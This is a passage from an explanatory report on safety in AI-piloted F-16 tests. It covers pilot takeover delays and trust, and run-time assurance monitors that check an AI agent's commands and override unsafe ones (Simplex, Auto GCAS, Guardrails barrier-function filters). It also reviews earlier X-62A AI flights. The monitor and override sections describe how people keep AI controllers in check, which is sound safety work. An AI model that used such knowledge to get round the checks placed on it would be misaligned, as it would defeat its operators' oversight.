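Some responses are also much slower than the average. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency. Those drivers had little reason to hurry, so the longest time is a poor estimate for a pilot in a diving jet. But a safety plan has to allow for the slowest likely response rather than the typical one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, treats the time a driver needs and the time the situation allows separately, and comparing them matters just as much in an aircraft.

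A pilot's trust in the agent also affects the delay. Taylor's slides borrow a definition of trust that uses three probabilities of success at a task: the agent's real chance, the pilot's own chance, and the chance the pilot believes the agent has. Suppose the agent would succeed 90 times in 100 and the pilot 95 times. A pilot who believes the agent would succeed 98 times trusts it too much and may wait when taking over would be better. If the agent would succeed 98 times but the pilot believes it would succeed only 80, the pilot trusts it too little and may interrupt good flying. In an early test, trusting the agent too little does much less harm than trusting it too much, because it usually means losing only some data.

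Hobbs and Li report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after it makes a mistake. In one study they cite, a pilot said pilots would probably turn off an automatic ground-collision system after a single error. Because trust can change this sharply, it is a poor guide to when a pilot should intervene.

### How researchers measured pilots' trust

The ACE program studied this problem in the air before the VENOM jets flew. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes many flights by Air Force test pilots in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa, where cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses. The pilot's job was to manage the wider battle while the AI handled the dogfight. This makes monitoring harder, because managing the battle takes time away from watching the agent.

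Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, ran an experiment of this kind with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. They tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload and scored their performance on the management task. As signs of trust, they measured how often pilots disengaged the AI and how often they checked on it, then compared these measures with the trust the pilots reported. Patrick Highland, the lead author, is very probably the officer who took over as AIR's program manager in July 2026.

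The method could detect trust but could not yet show whether it was justified, because rarely checking the agent looks the same whether the agent is reliable or bad. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to classify the measured trust as appropriate, too high or too low.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded through ACE, on a system to help pilots divide their attention. Pilots did other combat tasks during live maneuvers while an AI agent appeared to be in control. With the system on, they did those tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. The results are encouraging, but the agent's control was simulated, and higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. For VENOM, it would be more important to measure how quickly pilots notice that an agent has started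 to fail.

### Being able to act

A pilot who is monitoring the agent might not be braced when it turns hard. Pilots prepare for high g by tensing their legs and abdomen, which helps keep blood in the head, and they usually know when to do this because they are about to pull the stick themselves. A pilot who passes out from high g typically can't fly for 20 seconds or more, and in the example dive the aircraft would lose at least 7,600 feet in that time.

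The Air Force planned for this danger. King reported in 2025 that engineers would use an F-16 simulator to confirm that the agent's commands couldn't "break the aircraft or pilot", and would study how to keep aggressive maneuvers within what a pilot's body can stand. The results are not public. SoarTech's display included a symbol showing the direction and strength of the next turn, with a spoken warning before high g. These features might help, but they weren't fully working when pilots evaluated them.

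As far as is publicly known, no one else could take over if the pilot passed out. Other test aircraft have had more options. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a small two-seat airplane in Canada that flew either with a safety pilot aboard or under remote supervision. A remote pilot could also fly it by hand from the ground station.

### Why test pilots may do better

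Much of this research concerns people who didn't expect trouble, but a test pilot studies the planned maneuvers before the flight, rehearses likely failures and watches for faults in the cockpit. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* summarizes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which eighteen pilots faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. They responded more slowly and made more mistakes when the event surprised them than when they expected it.

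A planned maneuver also makes faults easier to recognize. If the plan calls for a level turn at 4 g and 20,000 feet, the pilot can agree on a minimum height and a maximum load before takeoff, then take over if the jet breaks either limit. The pilot doesn't need to understand the agent's reasons. Bainbridge's worry about fading manual skill hardly applies either, because test pilots regularly fly by hand and took off by hand on these flights.

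This argument is strong for the July flights. It is consistent with the safety record of the X-62A, whose pilots never needed the safety switch in its dogfights, according to the U.S. Air Force. The argument gets weaker as the agent gains freedom. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents would move on to dogfighting and eventually to fights with four aircraft on each side. A pilot in such a fight can't know the agent's next turn and also has other aircraft to watch.

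A pilot who expects a failure may still not have time to stop it. Bainbridge concluded that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response. A hard pull toward the ground at low altitude would be such a failure, so a VENOM jet also needs protection that can act faster than its pilot.

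## How the agent's commands are kept within safe limits

In the simulator tests that King described in 2025, the goal was to keep the jet within its flight envelope "regardless of the commands given to it". The flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude, angle and load in which the jet can safely fly.

Engineers can't confirm that the jet will stay safe by trying every sequence of commands. If an agent sends ten commands a second, each with only 25 possible values, three seconds of flight allow about 10^42 sequences, far more than any computer could run. To keep the jet safe whatever the agent does, engineers need a mechanism that limits every command, and they can use the simulator to look for faults in that mechanism.

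The equipment presumably passed the simulator tests, because King wrote that ground testing would begin only after they had been cleared. King's 2026 account of the ground tests doesn't mention limits on commands.

### Why the pilot needs a tighter limit than the jet

The F-16's built-in limit of 9 g is better suited to the aircraft than to the person inside. The heart pumps blood up about 30 centimeters to the brain, and blood pressure drops by about 23 millimeters of mercury over that distance for each g. Average pressure near the heart is roughly 95 millimeters of mercury, so a relaxed person sitting upright has almost no blood pressure at the brain by about 4 g. Fighter pilots withstand more by straining their muscles and wearing suits that squeeze their legs.

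A simple cap on g wouldn't fully protect the pilot either. The brain can work for a few seconds without fresh blood, so a pilot may tolerate a brief peak but faint if the same load continues. Tolerance also drops just after the jet pushes its nose down hard enough to make the pilot feel light. An agent that pushed down and then pulled up sharply could therefore knock out a pilot at a load that would normally be safe. A good limit would have to account for how quickly the load builds, how long it lasts and what came before it.

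The tighter limit also affects what the tests can measure. At 450 knots, a level turn has a radius of about 2,000 feet at 9 g and about 3,000 feet at 6 g. If VENOM caps its agents at 6 g to protect the pilot, their turns will be wider than they could be in an uncrewed jet with the same performance. The Air Force has not said what cap it uses.

### A monitor and a backup controller

When engineers don't fully trust a controller, they can use run-time assurance, which checks the controller's commands during flight and replaces or alters the unsafe ones. Hobbs and Li describe it as a "white-box" system, which engineers fully understand, monitoring a "black-box" one, such as a neural network or a human.

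The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain the traditional design, which would work like this on a jet:

1. The untrusted controller, such as an AI agent, calculates a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the jet could still recover safely if it carried out that command.
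3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup controller, which engineers have already verified.
5. The untrusted controller gets control back once the jet meets a set condition, such as flying level above a minimum height.

The second step requires looking well ahead. In the 30-degree dive at 450 knots from the discussion of late takeovers, a 5 g pull-out used about 600 feet. A jet at 500 feet in that dive will still be above the ground a tenth of a second later, but a 5 g pull-out can no longer save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish between states that break no rule now and the smaller set of states from which the aircraft can keep obeying the rules. A monitor has to keep the jet in the smaller set.

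If the fifth step returns control to the agent as soon as the danger passes, the agent may immediately repeat the bad command, making the jet jerk as control switches back and forth between the agent and the backup. One solution is to let the backup finish its maneuver before handing control back.

The monitor and backup don't depend on how the agent works, so engineers don't have to verify them again for each new agent. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller. If an agent keeps triggering the backup, neither it nor its developers will learn much about combat.

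The backup controller can be difficult to verify for an aircraft as complicated as a fighter. Mehmood and colleagues propose a version in which neither controller has to be verified in advance. At every step, the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's command. The monitor simulates that sequence and stores it if it is safe. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the aircraft continues with the last safe sequence. In their simulations of F-16s crossing a circle, two jets collided when neural networks controlled them directly. With the checks added, 15 jets crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. The method still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft will move.

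### The ground-collision system on F-16s

The Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16s since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. It finds the jet's position by GPS and compares the jet's path with a stored terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

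The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path would reach a safety buffer above the terrain, the system performs the maneuver. It returns control once the jet is clear. It uses the same maneuver every time, which makes testing easier and lets pilots know what to expect.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case is unusually clear evidence that the system saved a life, because the pilot could not have taken control in time.

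By 2023 the system had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to Hobbs and Li. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and is probably older. Some of these pilots might have recovered without help. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, which the system is meant to prevent. The U.S. Air Force reports that before it adopted the system, its testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and recorded no failures.

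The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots distrust it and switch it off.

To find out when an automatic recovery would be unwelcome, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground and start recovering when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. In the 30-degree dive, the jet loses about 570 feet in 1.5 seconds and another 600 in the pull-up, so the system would act below about 1,170 feet if the jet's wings were already level. A test pilot supervising an AI agent should normally have taken over well before then.

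Auto GCAS also doesn't act during landing or aerial refueling, or when the jet is too slow, its angle of attack is too high, or equipment the system needs has failed. The low-speed gap matters for an agent because the F-16's ordinary limiter can also fail at very low speeds, so an agent that lost too much speed near the ground might get no help from either system.

### How a control barrier function works

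Auto GCAS does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A safety filter makes smaller changes to the agent's commands earlier. Many such filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit.

The number is written h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, including its position, speed and attitude. The state is safe when:

h(x) ≥ 0

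For an altitude floor, h can be the jet's height above the floor. It is zero at the floor and negative below it. The filter also requires:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The rule lets h shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. At zero, h may not shrink at all, so the jet can't pass through the floor.

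Suppose α is 0.5 per second. At 1,000 feet above the floor, the jet may descend at up to 500 feet a second. At 200 feet, it may descend at up to 100. If an agent keeps requesting a descent of 300 feet a second, the filter changes its commands like this:

| Height above the floor | Fastest descent allowed | Descent after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 feet | 500 feet a second | 300 feet a second |
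| 600 feet | 300 feet a second | 300 feet a second |
| 400 feet | 200 feet a second | 200 feet a second |
| 200 feet | 100 feet a second | 100 feet a second |
| 0 feet | 0 feet a second | 0 feet a second |

Above 600 feet, the filter passes the agent's commands through unchanged. Below that, it chooses the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested. When a command has several parts, such as roll rate and g-load, engineers have to decide how to compare a change in one with a change in another. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving each part a weight.

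A larger α lets the agent fly more freely but makes the filter act later. With α at 1 per second, the filter would not change the 300-foot-a-second descent until the jet was 300 feet above the floor. The jet would then have less room to slow its descent, though the extra freedom might be useful in combat.

### Why the filter needs a backup maneuver

The jet needs time and room to pull up and change its descent rate, but the table is based on an instant change.

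At 450 knots, a descent of 500 feet a second is a dive of about 41 degrees. The filter allows this at 1,000 feet above the floor, but to stay within its limit, the jet would have to start slowing its descent by 250 feet a second every second, which would take about 11 g, more than an F-16 can pull. A 5 g pull-out from the same dive takes about 1,100 feet of altitude, so even if it began at once, the jet would drop about 100 feet below the floor.

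The filter can use a more complicated function that accounts for the jet's descent rate as well as its height. This solves part of the problem, but Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their guarantee if they simply add limits on how hard the aircraft can maneuver. They tuned their controller to keep its commands reasonable and suggested a backup maneuver as a stronger solution for later work.

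With this method, the computer repeatedly simulates a safe maneuver starting from the jet's current state. For an altitude floor, the safety margin is the height of the lowest point on the simulated path above the floor. In the 41-degree dive, the margin is about minus 100 feet if the jet is 1,000 feet above the floor, and about 400 feet if it is 1,500 feet above. The filter has to act while the margin is positive. The maneuver must also finish in a condition the jet can safely maintain, such as level flight, because otherwise the jet could avoid the floor during the maneuver and hit it soon afterward.

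### The Guardrails flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a filter of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. The team made five flights with the Air Force's Test Pilot School between September 9 and 20, 2024, and the filter completed all 14 planned tests. As far as the team knows, nobody had previously used control barrier functions on a full-size airplane.

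A human pilot supplied the commands, often trying to break the limits. Guardrails enforced a maximum and minimum g-load, an altitude floor and ceiling, and a geofence (a boundary the jet must not cross). Some tests applied all these limits at once. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, which would take the jet away from the boundary.

Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly to the backup. It mixes the two commands:

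command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ rises smoothly from nearly 0, when the margin is large, to 1 when it reaches zero. The formula is λ = e^(−β × h), where h is the margin and β sets how close the jet must be before the filter has much effect. If β were 0.005 per foot, λ would be about 0.14 at a margin of 400 feet and 0.61 at 100 feet. Suppose the pilot requests 0.5 g to push the nose down while the backup calls for 1.5 g. The jet would receive a command for about 0.6 g at the larger margin and 1.1 g at the smaller. (These values are only an illustration.)

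The altitude tests had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through both, but the jet stayed between them. The pilot kept some control throughout, though the jet bounced gently up and down near the limits as control shifted between pilot and filter. The researchers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the filter more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some.

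The geofence tests were harder because the filter had to coordinate roll and g-load. In one test, Guardrails turned the jet to fly alongside the boundary, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll across it. The filter had almost full control by then and kept the jet from crossing.

In the g-load tests, Guardrails kept its commands within the allowed range of 0.2 to 4 g, but the jet still exceeded that range by fractions of a g because its real response was more complicated than the filter's model. Singletary and colleagues count these tests as successes and suggest setting the command limit slightly inside the real one. That is reasonable, but the "all passed" result includes tests in which the jet exceeded a limit.

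The researchers' model of the aircraft treated the jet as a single point and left out wind and angle of attack. They didn't have Guardrails control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. They suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to help prevent this. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety software commercially, which is a reason to want an independent test.

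The biggest question for VENOM is whether the results would carry over to an AI agent. A pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test of the filter, probably more demanding than an agent flying well. But tests with a human pilot can't show how the filter would handle the very rapid command reversals an agent might make.

### A filter around a neural network

Molnar and colleagues had already tried a related filter with an AI controller, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data. The controller was a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that sent commands for engine power, roll rate and g-load.

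The simulated jet began by flying toward another aircraft, and the filter changed the network's commands so that the jet avoided a collision. The filter calculated its commands from a much simpler model of the aircraft than the simulation used, so this was a check that a simple filter can work on a more realistic jet. The simulation also monitored limits that the filter didn't enforce, including angle of attack and the movement of the control surfaces. The researchers tuned the filter until the jet avoided the collision without exceeding those limits.

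The network only had to hold a chosen altitude, heading and speed, not win a fight, and the paper reports one kind of encounter. The experiment shows that a filter can override a neural network that would otherwise fly into danger, but it is much weaker evidence that a filter could do the same for an agent that keeps maneuvering close to another aircraft.

### Hazards a filter can miss

A filter protects only against dangers that its designers specified and the aircraft can detect. Auto GCAS can't avoid a new radio tower missing from its map. A filter for avoiding other aircraft needs their positions, which may be hard to get in the fights beyond visual range that AIR is preparing for. A faulty altitude reading could make a filter steer the jet toward the ground, so the filter has to check its sensors as well as the agent's commands.

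Separate limits can conflict. In one Guardrails test, the pilot reached the altitude floor and pulled hard to climb away, but the filter held the load to 4 g to protect the pilot. This worked because the floor was a set altitude with open air below it. Near the ground, the same cap could be fatal. In the 30-degree dive, a 4 g pull-out uses about 800 feet of altitude, 200 more than a pull-out at 5 g. Engineers have to decide in advance when avoiding a crash justifies a higher load.

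A filter can also stop a maneuver that would have been safe. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails began acting fairly far from the altitude floor. In a dogfight, an agent might dive toward the floor to gain speed and escape, but the filter could flatten the dive and let the opponent catch up. Engineers can reduce the safety margin, but then an error in the filter's model is more likely to let the aircraft cross a limit.

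Even so, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* argues that using a filter to change a command near a limit wastes less test time than stopping the software.

The framework, published in 2026, also recommends using filters during training to keep the agent away from unsafe states. But engineers need to record every change the filter makes. Otherwise they may credit the agent with flying that was partly the filter's work, or fail to notice that it has learned to rely on the filter. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long a safety system is in control and how much it changes the commands. The Air Force has published neither figure for VENOM.

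### What protects the VENOM jets

DARPA and the Air Force have not said whether the VENOM jets carry Auto GCAS, Guardrails or any other safety filter, but King's description of the simulator tests suggests that something limits the agent's commands. The F-16's own limiter could provide part of this protection. If engineers added a tighter limit for the pilot, they most likely put it in the autonomy kit, since DARPA says they left the jet's core software unchanged.

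The jets may well have Auto GCAS. Asia Times reported that all F-16s from the Block 40 production version onward with digital flight controls have it, and that older ones were due to get it, but the announcements of the VENOM flights don't say which version the jets are. If they do have it, engineers would have to make sure that its pull-up takes priority over the agent's commands, or the agent could keep pushing the nose down while Auto GCAS tried to raise it.

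The jets are less likely to carry Guardrails in the form that flew in 2024. That version connected to the X-62A through special Lockheed Martin equipment, and nobody has reported the same equipment on a VENOM jet. But the Air Force Research Laboratory has relevant expertise close to the program. Kerianne Hobbs, who helped write the studies of run-time assurance and of the simulated X-62A, has worked in the laboratory's Autonomy Capability Team, the same team as VENOM's deputy program manager, Terry Wilson.

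## What earlier AI flights on the X-62A showed

AI agents first flew an F-16 in December 2022, more than three and a half years before the July flights at Eglin. They flew the X-62A, which the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base has used since 1992. For most of that time, the school mainly used it to let students practice flying an aircraft that handles badly without the danger of flying a real one.

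The X-62A can do this because it imitates other aircraft. When the pilot moves the stick, a computer calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond, then moves the X-62A's own control surfaces to produce that motion. A student who commands a quick roll might get the slow roll of a heavy transport. Hatch (2023) writes in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* that the jet can now simulate any aircraft, but it still can't turn harder or fly faster than its own airframe and engine allow.

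The U.S. Air Force's *X62A Vista* describes an upgrade that replaced the system the jet uses to imitate other aircraft and added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation to support tests of autonomy. Calspan, which works on the imitation software, says the new version first flew on September 20, 2022. AI agents were flying the jet less than three months later.

Together, the two systems let engineers try an agent on a jet that handles like the uncrewed aircraft the agent may later fly. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the MQ-20 drone as an example. In the first AI flights, though, the X-62A, itself a modified F-16, used a computer to imitate a standard F-16, whereas VENOM agents fly actual F-16s.

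### The safety trips

The X-62A also has a protection system from the late 1990s, which the Air Force left unchanged during the upgrade. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet nears one, a "safety trip" shuts off the experimental system, steadies the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot. A safety trip ends the experiment at once, whereas Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the same jet in 2024, gradually mixes its corrections into the commands.

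*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the limits keep experiments inside a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's own. This leaves the safety pilot room to recover. For example, if the jet can withstand 9 g and engineers set the limit at 7 g (an invented figure), an agent that pulled too hard would be disconnected with 2 g still in reserve. The jet also goes back to handling like a normal F-16, so the safety pilot doesn't have to fly it in an emergency while it imitates another aircraft.

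Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because the situation still seems to be getting worse at first. He also said every AI test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Since he called the agents "completely unproven robots" in the same interview, his confidence must come from the trips. In a dogfight, however, one of the main dangers is colliding with the other aircraft, and the Air Force has not said whether any of the limits concern the distance to it.

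The trips also speed up testing, because engineers don't have to prove the jet safe again for each new agent. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. The Air Force hasn't described anything similar on the VENOM jets, so engineers there may have to work more slowly.

### The first AI flights, December 2022

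The laboratory counts 12 AI flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, shared by two programs. ACE agents fought dogfights, and agents from the laboratory's own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, fought one opponent at a time beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated. AI agents had therefore practiced combat beyond visual range in a real fighter well before AIR's agents flew at Eglin.

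EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied an ACE agent, and engineers could replace one program's agent with the other's in minutes. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, without saying what they were. Even a small difference can matter because, if the simulated jet rolls slightly faster than the real one, an agent may learn to start its turns too late.

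### The dogfights of September 2023

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. That averages about 4,800 lines a flight. The line count is better evidence of how fast the team worked than of how much the agents improved, because a changed line can be anything from a corrected label to a new safety rule.

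Updates took as little as 14 hours to get into the air, Hatch reports. Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, described even quicker changes in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Engineers uploaded software while the jet waited to take off, and the crew switched between versions of the same agent in flight.

At first, the simulations had no rule against overstressing the aircraft, so an agent could have learned to win with turns that would break a real jet. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the developers added such a rule before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

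Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that AI agents flew the X-62A against a real F-16 with a human pilot over a couple of weeks in September 2023. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, described the order of the setups in a video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The AI first flew defensively, which usually means starting with the opponent behind and trying to escape. It then flew offensively, starting with the advantage, and finally the jets met nose to nose.

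This order probably left the most dangerous setup until last, since two jets flying at each other close the gap at their combined speed. When one jet chases another, the gap closes fairly slowly, and with the AI in front, the human behind could back off.

Karlen said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That is almost certainly their combined speed, with each jet flying at about 600 miles an hour. At that rate, two jets heading straight for each other would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had little chance to prevent a collision if the agent had suddenly turned the wrong way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, but an F-16 can reach that speed only in a fairly straight dash at high altitude, not in a turning fight.

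The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. Hefron said they hadn't needed to take control from the AI in the flights before the dogfights either. This is a good record, but it includes only takeovers by the pilots. Safety trips also take control from the agent, and the Air Force has not said how many occurred. Gray's description of a trip suggests there may have been some, though he could have been recalling other tests.

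DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (April 17, 2024) dates this first dogfight to 2023. Some accounts give April 2024, which is when DARPA announced it. DARPA also says the combat maneuvers were continuing in 2024, so a mention of AI dogfights in that year isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Who won

Officials refused to give the win rate, citing national security. Hefron argued that the purpose was to find a safe way to test AI in air combat, and that asking who won missed this. That fairly describes a first test, but without the win rate outsiders cannot judge how well the agents fought.

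Other remarks suggest that they did well. DefenseScoop reports that in December 2023 Kendall said the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. But he added that this depended on how DARPA had structured the test, and he didn't say whether he meant simulated or live fights. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that some versions tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots by May 2024, but gives no numbers.

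Kendall attributed the AI's advantage to reaction time, saying that a pilot needs a few tenths of a second and the AI a microsecond. A microsecond is much too short for the whole system. Agents in DARPA's 2020 simulated dogfights sent commands 50 times a second, or one every 20,000 microseconds, and a real jet then needs time to move its control surfaces and start turning. The AI can still react tenths of a second sooner than a person.

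### Kendall's flight

Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat on May 2, 2024. Copp, who was at Edwards to watch, reported that the flight lasted an hour, reached 5 g and brought the jet within 1,000 feet of a human-flown F-16. Shield AI's software was in control, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

The Air Force's account differs slightly. In *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, Hatch and Kozaitis write that the agents responded to a "simulated threat", which may mean that the F-16 was playing the enemy. They also write that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". They probably meant during the combat maneuvers, not during takeoff and landing, since crews on later AI flights took off by hand.

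After landing, Kendall said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said humans would always oversee their use. The flight offered little evidence for that trust, because following an F-16 through a planned exercise tests an agent's flying and doesn't show whether it can tell an enemy from a friendly aircraft.

### Evading a simulated missile

In fall 2025, Test Pilot School students in a project called Have Remy flew agents that Lockheed Martin had built to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) reports more than 100 test points and says that none of the company's AI systems had directly controlled the X-62A before.

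According to Aerospace America, which gives the fullest account, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. For example, the simulated jet might respond a little too quickly in one run and a little too slowly in the next. An agent that copes with all the variations is more likely to cope with the real jet, which no simulation matches exactly. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage of about half a dozen flights.

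The jet flew real maneuvers against a simulated missile. A crew of two took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew until it dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the jet exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over to land or set up another run.

The AI agent aboard was responding to simulated data. There was no missile for a sensor to detect, although Defense One reports that the AI "detected the missile". The flights therefore tested how the agent would maneuver after a warning, but not whether a real F-16 would give that warning in time.

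A fighter pilot would recognize most of the maneuvers, but not all of them. First Lieutenant James Wang, an engineer in the front seat, recalled a left turn by one agent. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick, but the agent banked right and pushed the nose down. This also curves the path to the left, because the belly of a jet banked to the right faces left. The crew floated out of their seats under negative g, and the jet then went into a dive.

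That maneuver might make sense in an uncrewed jet, but it is hazardous with people aboard, because negative g leaves them less able to withstand a hard pull immediately afterward. It is also a real example of why a VENOM pilot may find it hard to tell whether an agent's strange maneuver is a mistake.

The participants said the project aimed to find out whether agents trained this way could fly a real jet as they had flown the simulated one. All three who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the agents could. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has said how often the agents escaped, and a figure would be hard to interpret because escape was impossible in some of the scenarios.

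### Intercepting a real jet

In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A toward a real T-38, a two-seat training jet. The project, called Have Heat, completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company and the Air Force announced the project on August 4.

The sensor was in Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. Unlike radar, it doesn't send out a signal that could reveal the jet using it. But a heat sensor measures direction much better than distance. A jet crossing 5 miles away at 300 miles an hour moves across the sensor's view at about 1 degree a second, and so does a jet crossing 10 miles away at 600. The X-62A could distinguish them by changing its own path and measuring how the direction to the other jet changed, or by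 getting the distance from another source. The announcements don't include which method the team used.

In this test the jet, the target and the sensor data were all real. No account mentions a real or simulated weapon, and an intercept ended with the X-62A in position to attack. People were aboard, and an Air Force photograph shows Rachel Kinard, the school's research director, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing leaving for one of the flights. The published accounts don't describe what the two did in the air, but they presumably took off by hand and monitored the agent as crews had on earlier flights.

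In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards said that in earlier dogfights, human operators locked onto the target while the AI flew. In April, the AI did both.

Nobody has said how many intercepts the team attempted, so the number 27 can't be read as a success rate. It is also unclear whether the T-38 tried to escape, and a jet that flies straight is much easier to follow than one that turns hard. A Lockheed Martin executive described the X-62A as "an operational combat aircraft", but only its sensor, the Legion Pod, is operational.

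According to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel project called Have Holidays put an outside developer's agent on the jet and tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. The rules could be relevant to VENOM, but the Air Force has not published them or the test results.

### How much of the information was "perfect"

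In July 2026, Valpiani told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had received "perfect" information and dealt with simulations, not live sensors. He said VENOM agents would have to use the fleet's own sensors and communications and would know no more than a human pilot does.

In DARPA's 2020 simulated dogfights, the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents had perfect information. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor errors. It also gave the agent the amount of damage its opponent had taken. An agent scored hits by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away.

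Giving an AI agent perfect information about its opponent removes much of the difficulty of air combat. A human pilot can lose an opponent in the sun or misjudge its distance, and then has to search for it or guess where it went. The agent never has to search or guess, so a win under those conditions is poor evidence of how it would fight with an F-16's radar.

Valpiani's description fits the December 2022 flights but fits the September 2023 dogfights less well, because the opponent was a real F-16. The agent still had to know where that jet was. The jet most likely reported its own position by radio, though the Air Force hasn't confirmed this. If it did, the agent had nearly perfect information about a real aircraft.

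The infrared intercepts are a clearer exception to Valpiani's statement that "all the previous research" by DARPA and the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. They took place three months before he spoke but weren't yet public. His statement is too broad if he meant that no agent had ever flown on live sensor data. It is more accurate for DARPA's own program, since the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin ran the intercepts.

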